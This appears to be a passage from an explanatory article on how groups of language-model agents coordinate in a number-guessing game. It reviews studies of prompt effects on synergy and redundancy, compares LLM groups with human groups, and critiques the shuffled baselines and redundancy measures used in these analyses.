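The plain groups showed synergy, because their agents' states jointly predicted later states, but not alignment, because triplets of agents did not predict the group's error. With the third prompt, triplets predicted the error, although the third agent added no information beyond the best pair. Riedl concludes that prompts can turn a collection of agents into an integrated group.

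The practical criterion gives weaker support than its p-values suggest. Only about 3.5% of groups passed at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Combining all the groups' p-values still gave a highly significant result, which is hard to interpret when so few groups passed individually.

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy on its own predicted success, but groups with more of both succeeded more often (p = 0.014 for the interaction). Riedl interprets redundancy as a sign that agents are pursuing the same goal and synergy as a sign that they are contributing different things, and argues that a group needs both. This analysis used only the first ten rounds so that slow groups would not show more synergy just because they played longer. It also adjusted statistically for the 23% of groups that had finished by then.

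Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so differences between the conditions are effects of the prompts. The evidence that synergy increases success is weaker, because Riedl did not randomly assign levels of synergy to the groups. The third prompt's estimated effect on success through synergy narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053).

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt.

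| Model | Success: plain | Success: persona | Success: persona and others' guesses | Groups with differentiated agents, same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 86%, 92%, 80% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 68%, 77%, 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 64%, 77%, 86% |
| Qwen3-235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | 89%, 94%, 97% |

Differentiation was not enough for groups to succeed. Most Llama-3.1-8B groups had differentiated agents, but they kept overshooting the target in both directions and rarely found it. Personas raised success for every model. Adding the instruction to think about others then lowered it for three of the four models, though these drops are uncertain with 100 groups per prompt.

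Qwen3 is a difficult case for the triplet measure because its groups succeeded at least half the time even though its triplets did not predict the group's error. Its agents tended to reason in circles when a guess of 8 had been too low and a guess of 9 too high, without recognising that the other players' changing guesses could explain both results. Riedl had to add an instruction to repeat the last guess if they kept reconsidering.

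### People and language models in the same game

In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) compared language models with earlier human data on this kind of game. They matched 18 human sessions, which had groups of 2 to 17 players. Each session had ten games of up to 15 rounds, with targets between 51 and 100. Players learned the direction of the error in every game and its size in half of them.

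The table shows the average number of rounds needed when the models reasoned step by step. Small groups had 2 or 3 players, medium groups 4 to 7, and large groups 10 to 17. A score of 15 means no group finished early.

| Players | Small: direction | Small: size | Medium: direction | Medium: size | Large: direction | Large: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9.3 | 4.3 | 10.8 | 8.7 | 12.9 | 11.1 |
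| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 13.7 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 6.7 | 5.0 | 10.5 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 14.6 | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.1 | 9.0 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 14.6 | 15.0 |

Someone who controlled every guess would need at most six rounds if told only the direction of the error, and at most two if also told its size. Knowing the size cut people's average number of rounds in small groups by more than half. Llama and Gemini did worse with it. But in small groups given only the direction, all four models beat people. In medium groups, both DeepSeek models beat people under either kind of feedback, and DeepSeek-V3 was more than three rounds faster than people when given only the direction.

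Maini and colleagues attribute the models' difficulties with numerical feedback partly to overreaction. If the total is 20 too high, the group should lower it by 20, a reaction slope of −1. The human slope averaged −0.767, so a human group would lower the total by about 15. The models' slope averaged −1.386, so they would lower it by about 28, leaving it about 8 too low. If each player in a two-player group tried to correct the whole error alone, the slope would be −2. Llama's slope was about −1.9 in small groups, which would replace the original error with one nearly as large in the opposite direction.

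Some people also divided the work by keeping the same number throughout a game. In numerical games, the share of human players who did this rose from 4% in small groups to 12% in medium and 19% in large ones. No language-model agent did this. Human groups also improved by 0.91 rounds per game with directional feedback and 0.57 with numerical feedback, while the models showed no reliable improvement.

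Groups that mixed models did no better. In small groups, telling the models to develop a consistent and distinct role and giving them the group's previous total slowed them in five of six comparisons. Unlike Riedl's prompt, this one did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the two are not a close match, but the result is a reason to doubt that asking for complementary roles reliably produces them. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

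### What the shuffled baselines rule out

Riedl and Rosas argue that researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" for so many different things that their claims can't be compared. They propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They want to use information decomposition to explain what simpler measures capture, not to replace those measures.

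Short records inflate estimates of information. If two agents flip fair coins for 11 rounds, a direct calculation from the ten transitions gives an average of nearly 0.7 bits of information about their joint next state, although the true value is zero. Subtracting the shuffled baseline removes most of this error, because a shuffled record has the same length and the same guesses, and therefore a similar bias.

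A different objection is that each agent may just be following its own habits. Shuffling the data answers this only if the shuffle preserves those habits. Riedl's main text describes a shuffle that preserves them, but the appendix describes one that moves blocks of two rounds for all agents together. Suppose two agents ignore each other and the feedback, and each repeats its previous state, high or low, 90% of the time. By Williams and Beer's measure, which Riedl used for the main pairwise test, they have 0.53 bits of synergy. Moving the blocks breaks about half the links between rounds and reduces the synergy to about 0.14 bits, so the agents' original synergy would appear well above the shuffled baseline. Shifting each agent's record by a different number of rounds would avoid this false positive.

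The shared feedback is another possible cause. It depends on everyone's guesses and every agent receives it, so one round's error can affect the next even if no agent thinks about the others. Riedl's simulated binary searchers address this more directly than shuffling does. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and used the simulated searchers as the baseline, only the third prompt produced significant pairwise synergy (p = 0.025). With the same three levels but a baseline that removed only time trends, the plain and persona groups showed significant synergy and the third prompt did not (p = 0.991). The conclusion about which prompt creates synergy therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

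Shuffling the data can't settle how to define redundancy, because the same definition applies to the real and the shuffled record. Riedl also tried the minimum rule, but this is a weak check because that rule also finds 1 bit of synergy between two unrelated coins when the target is the pair. Under the equation for synergy, each extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy when the mutual informations are fixed. A rule that tends to overstate redundancy therefore tends to overstate synergy too, although Riedl calls the minimum rule conservative for this tendency. Riedl and Rosas now recommend reporting a second measure from a different family, which could disagree with the first.

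Shuffling also cannot show that synergy is useful. The pairwise test concerns two agents' next guesses, which may have little to do with the target, so a positive result does not by itself meet Riedl and Rosas's requirement that the outcome matter for the task. They also warn that the decomposition alone cannot establish causes, and recommend interventions. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026), one of their main examples, researchers disabled components inside language models and found that disabling the most synergistic ones harmed performance on complex tasks the most. The equivalent in the guessing game would be to fix one agent's number partway through and see whether the others compensate.
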